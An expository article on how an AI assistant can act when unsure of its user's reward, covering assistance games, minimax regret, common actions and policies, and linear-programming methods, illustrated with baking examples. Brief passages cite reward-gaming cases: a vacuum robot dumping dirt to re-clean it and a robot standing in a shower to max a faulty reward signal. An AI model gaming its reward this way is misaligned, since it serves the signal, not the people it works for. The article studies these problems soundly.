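# Acting under reward uncertainty when no action is good under every candidate reward

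## What does it mean that no action is good under every candidate reward?

An agent faces reward uncertainty when it acts on someone's behalf without knowing exactly what that person wants. In research on AI assistants, the agent is the *assistant*, the person is the *user*, and a *reward function* represents the user's wishes by assigning higher numbers to what the user likes better. An assistant under reward uncertainty works with several *candidate rewards*, any one of which may be the user's true reward function. Very often the uncertainty does no harm, because the same next step is sensible whichever candidate is true. It becomes a problem when every available action, including doing nothing, turns out badly under at least one candidate.

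The claim that no action is good under every candidate reward leaves open how poor an outcome must be to count as bad, and whether to judge only the next step or also everything that follows it. Either choice can change whether the claim is true.

### States, policies and values

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, with everything in it that matters to the task: dough on the counter, oven cold, user out. In each state the assistant chooses an *action*, the action earns some reward, and the world passes, perhaps with an element of chance, to its next state. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions, covering every state that may come up. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. (Many models also multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.)

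A policy has a value under each candidate reward, where $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ if candidate $i$ is true, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy reaches under that candidate. The assistant also has a *prior*, which is the probability it assigns to each candidate before seeing further evidence.

Judging a single action takes one more quantity, the *optimal action value*:

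$$Q_i^*(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_i^*(s')\right]$$

Here $R_i(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of action $a$ under candidate $i$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. So $Q_i^*$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then doing whatever is best under candidate $i$ for the rest of the task. This value is optimistic because it assumes that the assistant will act from the next step on as though it knew candidate $i$ to be true, and that assumption may well be false.

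The *regret* of a policy under candidate $i$ is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy followed, $V_i^*(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s)$. For a single action, it is $V_i^*(s) - Q_i^*(s,a)$. The *maximum regret* of a policy is its largest regret over all candidates, and the *minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses the word differently. Its "assistance regret" measures a learning algorithm over many rounds, and the user's preference can change between rounds.

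### The assistance game

The standard model of an assistant that does not know its user's reward is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward. The game starts with a world state and a reward parameter drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the parameter. At every step, both players choose an action and see what the other did. The robot does not need to be told to learn about the human, because learning raises the reward they share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about the parameter, which here means the probabilities it gives to the candidate rewards. *AssistanceZero*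 (2025) recommends assistance games as an alternative way to train AI assistants because they explicitly account for uncertainty about the user's goal.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explains the advantages of this model, and Shah described its main example in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but it does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, and it cannot reach her at the office. If it guessed, it would probably be wrong. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants, and adds it.

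Shah contrasted this with a design in two separate modules. One module interacts with the human and arrives at a guess about the reward, possibly in the form of probabilities over several rewards. It hands the guess to the other module, which maximises expected reward and has no means of asking anything further. Such a system cannot even represent the plan "crust, question, filling", because the question sits in the middle of the work. (Shah was candid that the paper concerns agents that are optimal for the mathematics, and leaves aside how anyone would build one.)

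The pie is the favourable case because the three recipes share many early steps, and Alice gets home before they diverge. Without those shared steps, the robot would have nothing safe to start on, and much would depend on its second-best options.

### One piece of dough

Suppose one piece of dough remains in the kitchen. The user wants either bread (candidate 1) or pizza (candidate 2), and the assistant assigns each a prior probability of one half. The user is out, and the assistant has a single turn, after which the dough is useless. It can bake a loaf, a pizza, or a focaccia, which would be a passable substitute for either, or it can leave the dough alone. Baking is irreversible. Because there is only one turn, each action is also a complete policy, and its optimal action value is the value of its result.

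| Option | Value if bread | Value if pizza | Regret if bread | Regret if pizza | Maximum regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pizza | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Focaccia | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Leave the dough alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best attainable value is 10 under either candidate, so each regret is 10 minus the value in the same row. Focaccia has the smallest maximum regret (the minimax regret), 4. No policy does better, even one that chooses among the options at random. Any option's values under bread and pizza add up to at most 12, so its two regrets add up to at least 8. The same is true of the expected regrets of a random choice, so in every case at least one of the two is 4 or more.

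Maximum regret is a coarse measure, as the bottom row shows. Leaving the dough alone gets the same score as baking a loaf, although the loaf is never worse and is much better if the user wants bread.

The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning the true reward before acting, compared with making the best choice on present beliefs. An assistant that knew the answer would earn 10 in either case. With only the prior, its best choice is focaccia, which has an expected reward of 6, so the value of perfect information is 4.

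The value of perfect information equals the minimax regret here only because the prior is even. It is the smallest *expected* regret any policy can have, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it, so it can be lower than the minimax regret but never higher. If the assistant were 90% sure of bread, a loaf would have an expected value of 9 and perfect information would be worth only 1. The minimax regret would still be 4, because it doesn't depend on the prior.

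### How good is good?

If "good" means "best", no action in the dough example is good under both candidates, and the same will hold in almost any realistic task with more than a few candidates. A useful definition needs some slack, so an action or policy counts as good if its regret is at most a chosen *tolerance*. At a tolerance of 5, focaccia is good whether the user wants bread or pizza. At a tolerance of 3, focaccia is good under neither candidate, the loaf is good only if the user wants bread, and the pizza is good only if the user wants pizza, so no action is good under both. The smallest tolerance at which some action is good under both is 4, the minimax regret.

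Whether any action is good under every candidate reward depends on the situation and on the tolerance, meaning how far an action can fall short of the best one and still count as good. Someone has to choose that tolerance, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A generous tolerance can be acceptable when the possible harm is a missed dinner preference, but presumably not when it is a deleted archive.

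The tolerance also assumes that values under different candidates are in the same unit. The dough example stipulates this common scale, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Adding a constant to every value under one candidate leaves all regrets unchanged, but multiplying those values does not. If the pizza column is multiplied by ten, focaccia has a regret of 40 when the user wants pizza, and baking a pizza becomes the option with the smallest maximum regret, at 10. Yet a user who always acts optimally behaves the same way on either scale, so the assistant cannot learn which scale is right by watching that user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier work that treats people as "noisily expert", with better actions more probable in proportion to the exponential of their value. Under such a model, people choose more consistently when the stakes are larger, so their choices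 carry information about scale, though only relative to the amount of noise the model assumes.

Focaccia is a *compromise action*, one that is best under no candidate but passable under all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example. A robot makes office supplies for a person who values paperclips and staples in unknown proportion. It can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the only candidates are "paperclips alone matter" and "staples alone matter", and each useful item is worth 1. The mixed batch earns 50 under either candidate, while a batch of a single product earns 90 if it is the right one and 0 if it is the wrong one. The mixed batch therefore has a regret of 40 under both candidates.

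In the original example, though, the weight on paperclips can be any number from 0 to 1. The mixed batch is the best thing the robot can make for weights between 4/9 and 5/9, so by the definition above it is no longer a compromise action, although its maximum regret is still 40. Whether an action is a compromise therefore depends on which candidate rewards are included.

### A cold oven

Now suppose the oven starts cold and the assistant has two turns. In the first turn it can heat the oven or take the *null action*, which means doing nothing for one step. In the second turn it has the same four options as before, but if the oven is still cold, it can't bake anything and the dough goes to waste. Heating the oven doesn't reduce the reward, and later rewards aren't discounted.

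Heating the oven has an optimal action value of 10 whether the user wants bread or pizza, because either can follow. Its regret is zero under both candidates. The null action has an optimal action value of 0 and a regret of 10 under both. Heating the oven is therefore a *common action*, meaning a first action that is good under every candidate, provided the right continuation for that candidate follows. Because its regret is zero, it is a common action at any tolerance, including zero.

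The proviso matters because the two tens in that calculation belong to different futures, and an assistant that learns nothing between its turns can get only one of them. A *common policy* is a complete policy, followed without learning more about the reward, that is good under every candidate. Here, every policy followed without learning more earns at most what some row of the table, or some random mixture of rows, offers. Heating the oven therefore delays the conflict by one step but leaves the minimax regret at 4, as it was with the hot oven. At a tolerance of 3, there is a common action but no common policy.

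If a policy that makes no random choices is good under every candidate reward, then so is its first action, because following that action with the best continuation cannot lower the value. Finding an action that is good under every candidate is therefore easier than finding such a policy, and an assistant may find one at several states in a row before reaching a state where none exists.

The value of postponing depends on what happens in the meantime. If the user comes home while the oven heats up and says "pizza", the assistant earns 10. If nobody comes, it faces the original choice again, with an expected value of 6. Alice's robot could safely make its crust because it expected her to come home. A *query*, a question to the user about the reward, takes time and attention, so the assistant has to decide whether asking is worthwhile before it acts.

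### Where the candidates come from

The dough example starts with two candidate rewards. In practice, the candidates are whichever rewards remain after the assistant has used its evidence, and ordinary kinds of evidence tend to leave more than one.

Instructions are short. *ADAPT* (2025) gives the examples of "prepare an omelet" at home and "organize incoming stock" in a warehouse, which name a task but include almost nothing about how the user would like it done. A hand-written reward function has the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up. Its designer presumably wanted a clean floor. The written reward matches that wish in the cases the designer had in mind but not in others, so even an explicit reward function is better treated as evidence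 about the true one.

Behaviour is ambiguous too. A user who buys flour and yeast and kneads dough might want bread or pizza. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in general many reward functions are consistent with the same observations. Several early algorithms selected one of them with a rule of thumb, which hides the disagreement between them. An assistant that settles on bread in this way will bake the loaf, with a possible regret of 10, and will have no reason to consider making focaccia or asking the user.

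How many candidate rewards remain plausible depends partly on how the user behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a navigation task. An expert who collected as much reward as possible taught the robot little beyond where the highest reward was. A demonstration designed to instruct passed through several areas of high reward and gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function.

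Asking the user questions narrows the set of candidate rewards further, but seldom to one. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski assume that people cannot state their reward function explicitly, so the user remains the main decision maker and the assistant advises. *ADAPT* reports that earlier methods built on large language models often failed to satisfy user preferences because they asked too few questions and did not stick to the answers. A training method that let the model ask for the information it lacked outperformed a baseline that reasoned step by step without such training by 6.1% on new users.

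Some of the gap is deliberate, and should be. In the TalkRL interview, Shah imagined a household robot that tries to learn its owner's entire reward function, so it asks what colour the house should be if it ever needs painting, and where the owner would prefer to hide from invading Martians. Each answer would tell the robot something true about the reward, but none is worth the interruption until a plan depends on it. A sensible assistant will therefore leave some candidates unresolved most of the time, and the great majority of them will never affect what it does.

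Seeing the results of an action does not always reveal which reward is correct either. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* models an assistant that sees the reward of what was done in each round but cannot work out what a different action would have earned. If such an assistant makes focaccia, it earns 6 whether the user wanted bread or pizza, so the probabilities are still one half each when the next piece of dough arrives. Baking a loaf would have revealed which one the user wanted, but it would have ruined dinner if the user wanted pizza.

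All of these calculations also depend on the true reward being one of the candidates. If the user wanted the dough kept raw for a neighbour, every regret in the table is wrong, and focaccia, despite its 4 in the table, is as bad a choice as the loaf.

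## How can one tell whether a common action exists?

With one piece of dough and four options, we can see from the table whether any option is good under both candidate rewards. A task with thousands of states and a dozen candidate rewards needs a procedure. The procedure for checking whether a common action exists is short. Checking for a common policy takes more work, and people can easily mistake evidence of a common action for evidence of a common policy.

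### Comparing lists of best actions

For each candidate $i$, solve the decision problem as if $i$ were known to be the true reward. Any standard planning method does this, and it yields the optimal action values $Q_i^*$. Then list the best actions in the current state:

$$A_i(s)=\{a : Q_i^*(s,a)=V_i^*(s)\}$$

An action that is best under every candidate exists exactly when these lists have a member in common, that is, when their intersection is not empty. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, each list grows to include the near misses:

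$$A_i^{\varepsilon}(s)=\{a : V_i^*(s)-Q_i^*(s,a)\le\varepsilon\}$$

In the dough example with a hot oven, the lists are {loaf} and {pizza} at tolerance zero, and raising the tolerance to 4 adds focaccia to both. The smallest tolerance at which the lists share an action can be computed directly as $\min_a\max_i\,[V_i^*(s)-Q_i^*(s,a)]$. The shared action is the one whose largest regret across the candidate rewards is smallest.

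This test does not use the prior. A candidate with a probability of one in a million can empty the intersection as easily as one with a probability of one half, so someone has to decide beforehand which candidates to include.

At tolerance zero, the same lists also determine whether a common policy exists. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that picking any optimal action for a reward in each state gives an optimal policy for that reward. So the assistant can compute the shared actions in every state, then cross out every state that has none. Next it crosses out every shared action that might lead to a crossed-out state, then every state that has lost all its shared actions. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, the remaining actions make up a policy that is best under every candidate; otherwise, no such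 policy exists.

In the cold-oven version of the example, the pruning takes two rounds. The first removes the state "oven hot, one turn left" because {loaf} and {pizza} do not overlap. The second removes the action of heating the oven, which leads to that state. Heating the oven was the only shared action at the start, so this round also removes the starting state.

This shortcut works only at tolerance zero, because small regrets add up. The regret of a policy is the sum of the regrets of the individual actions it takes, each weighted by its probability and its discount. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, an assistant with a regret of 1 at every step has a total regret of 10. So every action in a policy can be good at tolerance 1 while the policy itself is bad at tolerance 5.

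### The fork

A shared first action can also be a mistake. Suppose the oven is hot and the assistant has two turns. A loaf and a pizza both need the dough kneaded once more, while focaccia has to go into the oven straight away. (In the cold-oven version focaccia was still available on the second turn. Here kneading rules it out.)

| First action | Second action | Value if bread | Value if pizza |
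|---|---|---|---|
| Knead | Bake a loaf | 10 | 0 |
| Knead | Bake a pizza | 0 | 10 |
| Bake focaccia | None | 6 | 6 |

Kneading has an optimal action value of 10 under both candidates, and baking focaccia has a value of 6 under both. Kneading is therefore the only best action under each, so it passes the intersection test with no regret. But if the assistant kneads and learns nothing before its second turn, it then has to guess which candidate is right. With even odds it earns 5 on average, less than the 6 it would have earned by baking focaccia.

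Whether kneading is better depends on the chance $q$ of learning the true reward before the fork. Kneading earns $10q+5(1-q)=5+5q$ on average, which exceeds 6 only when $q$ is above 0.2. The prior also matters, because an assistant that is more than 60% sure of either candidate does better by kneading even if it never hears from the user again.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse the general version of this situation, in which a human reveals the whole reward function at some random time and the assistant can learn nothing more about it until then. They give two everyday examples. An Uber driver without a passenger waits where a range of likely customers would be quick to reach, and an empty restaurant prepares for a range of likely orders. They prove that the value of the assistant's behaviour before the revelation has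 two parts, which are the reward it collects in the meantime, averaged over the candidates, and its average ability, from the state it has reached, to do well once it knows which candidate is true.

The intersection test covers only the second part and assumes the revelation comes right after the first action. At the other extreme, Turner and colleagues show that as the expected time of the revelation goes to infinity, the assistant cannot do better than maximise the average reward, which in the fork means focaccia.

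For the cases in between, Turner and colleagues show that if the chance $p$ of a revelation is the same at every step, the assistant can find its best interim behaviour by solving one ordinary decision problem. The reward of a state in that problem is $(1-p)$ times the average reward there, plus $p$ times the average of the best values attainable from there under the various candidates. The discount factor is $(1-p)\gamma$. This is much easier than planning with hidden information in general. The result depends on the assistant's actions not affecting when the revelation comes, but they point out that an agent that ventures too far away may be hard to reach and correct.

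### Why agreement between every two candidates is not enough

Comparing many candidates two at a time isn't enough to show that a common action exists. Even in a task with a single step, every two candidates can share a good action when no action is good under all of them.

Suppose the assistant now knows that the user wants pizza, and the pizza has room for one topping. The user hates exactly one of olives, anchovies and mushrooms and is equally happy with the other two, but the assistant does not know which one the user hates.

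| Topping | Value if the user detests olives | Value if anchovies | Value if mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olives | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Anchovies | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every two candidates share a best action. If the only possibilities were olives and anchovies, mushrooms would be safe. But each topping has a regret of 10 under one of the three candidates, so the three lists share no action at any tolerance below 10. The pattern extends to any number of toppings. With twenty, any nineteen candidates share a best action, but all twenty do not. In general, the assistant therefore has to intersect all the lists to tell whether a common action exists.

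Pairwise overlap does guarantee a common action when the actions can be ordered along a line, unlike toppings, and the acceptable actions under each candidate form an unbroken range. Suppose the assistant is choosing an oven temperature, and the acceptable ranges of every two candidates overlap. Then the highest of the lower limits is no greater than the lowest of the upper limits, and any temperature between those two limits is acceptable under every candidate.

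### One mixture instead of many candidates

The pruning procedure needs the best actions under every candidate reward in every state. Another test checks for a common *optimal* policy using only the highest value achievable from the start under each candidate and the solution to one additional decision problem.

Turner proves that a policy that is optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for every non-negative combination of them. This holds because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to collect it, with later visits discounted. If policy $\pi$ does at least as well as every other policy under both $R_1$ and $R_2$, we can multiply the two sets of inequalities by non-negative $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and add them to show that $\pi$ also does at least as well under $\alpha R_1+\beta R_2$.

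To turn this into a test, give every candidate a weight $w_i$ greater than zero, with weights that add up to 1, and form the mixed reward $R_w=\sum_i w_iR_i$. Let $V_w^*$ be the best value any policy reaches under the mixture. Then

$$\sum_i w_iV_i^*(s)-V_w^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\sum_i w_i\left[V_i^*(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve. No regret is negative and every weight is positive, so this average is zero exactly when some policy has zero regret under every candidate. A common optimal policy therefore exists exactly when the mixture's optimal value equals the weighted sum of the candidates' optimal values. In that case, any optimal policy for the mixture is optimal for every candidate, so the planner that ran the test has already found one.

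With even weights on bread and pizza, the mixed reward gives a loaf 5, a pizza 5 and focaccia 6. The weighted sum of the candidates' optimal values is 10, but the best value under the mixture is only 6, so no common optimal policy exists. The result is the same with the cold oven, even though a common action exists there. In the fork, the best first action under the mixture is to bake focaccia, although kneading is the best first action under each candidate. Turner's result applies to whole policies but fails for first actions, because "knead, then bake a loaf" and "knead, then bake a pizza" are different policies that begin with the same action.

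The gap also bounds the minimax regret. An optimal policy for the mixture has an average regret equal to the gap, and no policy has a lower average, so the minimax regret is at least the gap. That policy's regret under candidate $i$ is at most the gap divided by $w_i$. With $m$ candidates and even weights, the minimax regret therefore lies between the gap and $m$ times the gap, which is 4 to 8 in the dough example. If the upper bound is below the tolerance, the optimal policy for the mixture is a common policy and the assistant can stop there. If the lower bound is above the tolerance, no common policy exists.

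Any positive weights work in principle, but very uneven ones are a bad idea when the planner's values are only approximate. Suppose the weights are 0.99 for bread and 0.01 for pizza. A loaf earns 9.9 under the mixture, only 0.1 short of the weighted sum. That looks like near agreement, although a user who wanted pizza would lose 10.

At tolerance zero, the test also doesn't require the rewards to be in common units. Turner shows that the rewards for which a given policy is optimal form a cone, so multiplying a reward by a positive number keeps it in the set. Whether the bread reward is on a scale of 10 or 100, the same policies are optimal for it, and the test gives the same result. The units do matter when the tolerance is above zero.

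The minimax regret will rarely be exactly zero. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that in reinforcement learning with several objectives, there may be no single policy that maximises every reward, so some further rule has to trade the rewards off. They also prove that one ordinary reward function can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Outside a few degenerate cases, ranking policies by their worst result is not a weighted sum. So no mixture of the rewards will reproduce the ranking of policies by maximum regret, and the minimax regret has to be calculated another way.

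### The linear program for minimax regret

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes a policy by its *visitation frequencies* $f(s,a)$, the total discounted probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ there. The value of the policy under candidate $i$ is a weighted sum, $r_i\cdot f=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)f(s,a)$. Dividing $f(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the policy.

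Frequencies belong to some policy exactly when they are non-negative and balance in every state:

$$\sum_a f(s',a)=\alpha(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. What flows out of a state must equal what starts there plus what flows in. (Anyone implementing this should take the matrix form from Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Regan and Boutilier print one diagonal term differently, in a way that does not match their own definition of $f$.)

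For a finite list of candidates, first compute each $V_i^*$, the best value from the starting distribution. The minimax regret is then the solution of a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \delta\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V_i^*-r_i\cdot f\le\delta\quad\text{for every candidate } i\\
& f \text{ is non-negative and balances in every state}
\end{aligned}$$

The variables are $\delta$ and the frequencies. Each candidate adds one constraint, which requires its regret to be at most $\delta$, and the program pushes $\delta$ down as far as the constraints allow. A common policy exists at a given tolerance exactly when the resulting $\delta$ is no greater than that tolerance, and the frequencies describe one such policy. Linear programs of this kind are routine to solve even with a large number of states. (Whether the assistant ought to choose the policy with the smallest maximum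 regret is a separate matter.)

For the dough with a hot oven, the frequencies are the probabilities of the four options. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities of loaf, pizza and focaccia. The two regret constraints are then $10-10x-6z\le\delta$ and $10-10y-6z\le\delta$. The solution is $z=1$ and $\delta=4$, which agrees with the table.

Action probabilities are less suitable as variables, because averaging those of two optimal policies can produce a policy that is not optimal. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that an optimal policy need not act optimally in states it never visits, so the set of optimal policies may not be convex. Suppose one policy turns left and would blunder if it were ever on the right, while another turns right and would blunder on the left. Both can be optimal. Averaging their action probabilities state by state produces a policy that visits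 both sides and sometimes blunders on each. Averaging their visitation frequencies preserves optimality, because it corresponds to tossing a coin at the start and then following one of the two policies throughout.

The program is easy to solve partly because it allows random choices. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) prove that, in a related worst-case problem, finding the best policy without random choices is NP-hard even when only one final reward is uncertain.

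One can also run the program once for each possible first action, barring all others on the first step. In the fork, this gives a worst-case regret of 4 for focaccia and 5 for kneading (followed by a coin toss between loaf and pizza). The intersection test gave kneading a regret of 0, so its worst-case regret is 0 if the assistant learns the true reward immediately afterwards and 5 if it never does. Focaccia's is 4 either way, since no later choice remains. By comparing the two numbers for each action, an assistant can see how much it is relying on later information from the user.

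### The largest value of perfect information

The gap in the mixture test has another name. Read the weights $w$ as a prior, and the gap is the value of perfect information. In the dough example this equalled the minimax regret at even odds but not at 90% bread. With random choices allowed, the two are always equal at the prior where information is worth most:

$$\min_f\max_i\left[V_i^*-r_i\cdot f\right]=\max_w\left[\sum_i w_iV_i^*-V_w^*\right]$$

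The maximum over candidates on the left side equals the maximum over priors $w$ of the average regret $\sum_i w_i\,[V_i^*-r_i\cdot f]$, because the largest number in a list equals the largest weighted average of the list. This expression is linear in the frequencies for a fixed prior and linear in the prior for fixed frequencies. Both range over closed, bounded and convex sets, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the minimum and the maximum to be swapped. The inner problem is then to find the policy that minimizes average regret at a given prior. That minimum is $\sum_i w_iV_i^*-V_w^*$, the value of perfect information at that prior.

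For the dough, let $p$ be the probability of bread. The value of perfect information is $10-\max(10p,\;10(1-p),\;6)$. It rises from 0 at $p=0$ to its maximum of 4 at $p=0.4$, stays there until $p=0.6$, and falls back to 0 at $p=1$. The minimax regret is also 4.

The toppings example shows why the equality needs random choices. If the candidates are equally likely, each topping has an expected value of 20/3, so perfect information is worth 10/3. Picking a topping uniformly at random has an expected regret of 10/3 under every candidate, which equals that value. Picking any one topping for certain has a maximum regret of 10.

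Statisticians have closely related results that use a *least favourable prior*, a prior that makes the lowest achievable average regret as high as possible. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) proves a minimax theorem of this kind for choosing the best of $J$ treatments after an experiment, and shows that some least favourable prior is concentrated on at most $J$ points. According to *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), the minimax regret rule is also optimal for a Bayesian with a least favourable prior.

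The equality makes it easy to check a claim that a common policy exists or that none does. One can show that a common policy exists at tolerance 3 by giving a policy and checking that its regret is at most 3 under each candidate. One can show that none exists by giving a single prior at which perfect information is worth more than 3. Even odds on bread and pizza are such a prior, and confirming this doesn't require searching through all the policies. A solver for the linear program usually also returns such a prior, since its multipliers for the regret constraints (the dual variables) are the weights of a least favourable prior.

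### When the candidates form a continuum

All of this assumes a finite list of candidates. Often the assistant has only limits on the rewards, for example that a clean floor is worth between 2 and 5 and a broken vase carries a penalty of at least 20. If the limits are linear and keep every reward bounded, the candidates fill a *polytope*, a many-sided solid in the space of all reward functions.

For any fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so it is greatest at a corner of the polytope. The linear program would therefore work with one constraint for each corner, but there can be too many corners to list. A small task with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 separate rewards, and if each has its own upper and lower limit, the polytope has $2^{50}$ corners, more than a thousand trillion.

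Regan and Boutilier avoid listing every candidate reward by adding constraints only as needed. They solve the linear program with a few candidates, then search the polytope for the reward under which the resulting policy has the largest regret. If this regret is greater than the current $\delta$, they add a constraint for that reward and solve again. Otherwise, they have found the minimax regret. In their experience this takes relatively few rounds, but the search in each round takes a lot of computation. It has to choose a reward and the best policy for that reward at the same time, which requires a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action. They also can't split the search up by time step, as planners usually do, because the reward could then change from one step to the next, making the worst case worse than it could be for any real user.

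Oh and Kim instead enumerate the policies that are uniquely optimal for some reward in the polytope. Each of these policies is optimal throughout a flat-sided region of the polytope. Their algorithm starts at any reward, finds the optimal policy and its region, steps across each side into the neighbouring region, and continues until it finds no new policies. A linear program over the collected policies then gives the minimax regret. The running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which can be very large. Oh and Kim cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing a minimax regret policy for a polytope is NP-hard, so some difficulty of this sort is probably unavoidable.

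The hardness comes from measuring regret, though, which isn't necessary at tolerance zero. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, it is enough to test one policy that is optimal for a reward in the interior of the polytope. By the same argument as in the mixture test, if any policy is optimal for the whole polytope, then this one is. Oh and Kim's condition for a policy to remain optimal is a list of linear inequalities in the reward, one for each pair of state and action. Checking that an inequality holds throughout the polytope takes one linear program, so the small task above needs 50.

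Checking the corners isn't enough to tell whether a common *action* exists. In the fork, kneading is the best first action if the user cares only about bread and also if the user cares only about pizza. The candidates can also include every mixture of these two rewards. Under an equal mixture, a loaf and a pizza are worth 5 each and focaccia is worth 6, so kneading has a regret of 1 even for an assistant that knows exactly what this user wants.

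## How much loss does disagreement between candidates force?

The dough example has a minimax regret of 4 out of a possible 10, and a linear program can find the minimax regret for other tasks. Some general limits can be found without computation, from how the candidates disagree and how much a wrong guess loses. If one candidate is the exact reverse of another, the assistant must risk losing at least half of what is at stake. In a much milder setting, the loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

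### A reward and its reverse

Candidates disagree most when one is the negative of the other. Let $V$ be the value of some policy under reward $R$, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest values that any policy has under $R$. Under $-R$, the same policy has a value of $-V$, and the best attainable value is $-m$. The policy's two regrets add up to

$$(M-V)+(-m+V)=M-m$$

If one candidate reward is the negative of the other, a policy's regrets under the two always add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies, because the policy's own value cancels. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half that difference.

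Suppose the assistant thinks the user either wants bread or dislikes it just as strongly. Under the reversed reward, a loaf is worth −10, focaccia −6, and the other two options 0. Baking a loaf has a regret of 0 if the user wants bread and 10 if the user dislikes it, while focaccia has regrets of 4 and 6. The assistant can reduce its maximum regret to 5 by tossing a coin to choose between baking a loaf and leaving the dough alone, and no policy does better.

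Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this bound for an agent whose reward signal may be wrong. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, so the reverse of $R$ is $1-R$. In each state, an unknown distortion turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. If every reward function and every distortion is possible, then for any reward and distortion, the reversed reward with a distortion that undoes the reversal produces exactly the same observations. The agent can never learn which reward is true, so every policy, including one that learns, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

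In their example, a household robot gets the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower, possibly because the water short-circuits its sensor. But if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the faulty one, and it has no way to decide without further information.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) applies the bound to an assistant that learns by watching a user of unknown rationality. It describes the user by a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Even an assistant that can predict the user's every action cannot recover the reward from those predictions alone, because for any reward some planner produces the same behaviour. A user who kneads dough may want bread and act sensibly, or may hate bread and reliably act against their own preferences.

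Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second user, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little complexity. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, and they acknowledge that it fails in some contrived programming languages. The half-range bound doesn't depend on this argument.

The bound holds only if the assistant ignores probabilities. An assistant that gives the reversed reward a probability of 1% can bake the loaf with an expected regret of only 0.1. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the assistant cannot get that 1% from observation alone. It also needs what they call a normative assumption, such as that people usually act in their own interest.

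### Very large candidate sets

The maximum regret is at least half the range, and it can be much higher. Suppose the user will eat only one of twenty dishes, and the assistant doesn't know which. That dish is worth 10 and the others are worth 0. However the assistant divides its probability among the dishes, at least one has a probability of 1/20 or less. That could be the dish the user will eat, so the maximum regret is at least 9.5.

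The half-range bound concerns complete policies, so a single action can still be good under every candidate. When the oven is cold, heating it has no regret under either the bread reward or its reverse, because the best and worst results both remain possible. A larger set of candidates can rule out such an action. Suppose the candidates include every way of assigning a reward between 0 and 1 to each action in each state. For any available action, including the null action, one candidate gives 0 for taking it in the current state and 1 for everything else. If the assistant has an alternative, the action has a regret of 1 under that candidate, a full step's reward. Every action is therefore bad under some candidate at any tolerance below 1.

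If a designer keeps adding candidates to be safe, the maximum regret eventually stops giving the assistant much guidance. Everitt and colleagues respond by restricting the possibilities. They assume that the designers have made the reward signal reliable in certain states, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that the signal is wrong in at most a fixed number of other states. They also show that even under these assumptions, agents that use Bayesian inference to correct for the errors can still come close to the maximum regret.

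### When a wrong guess costs only the missed help

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies a setting in which the candidates are the possible goals of a user whom the assistant is helping. In its *hidden-goal model*, the user and the assistant take turns acting. Both see the state of the world, but only the user knows the goal, which stays the same until the task ends.

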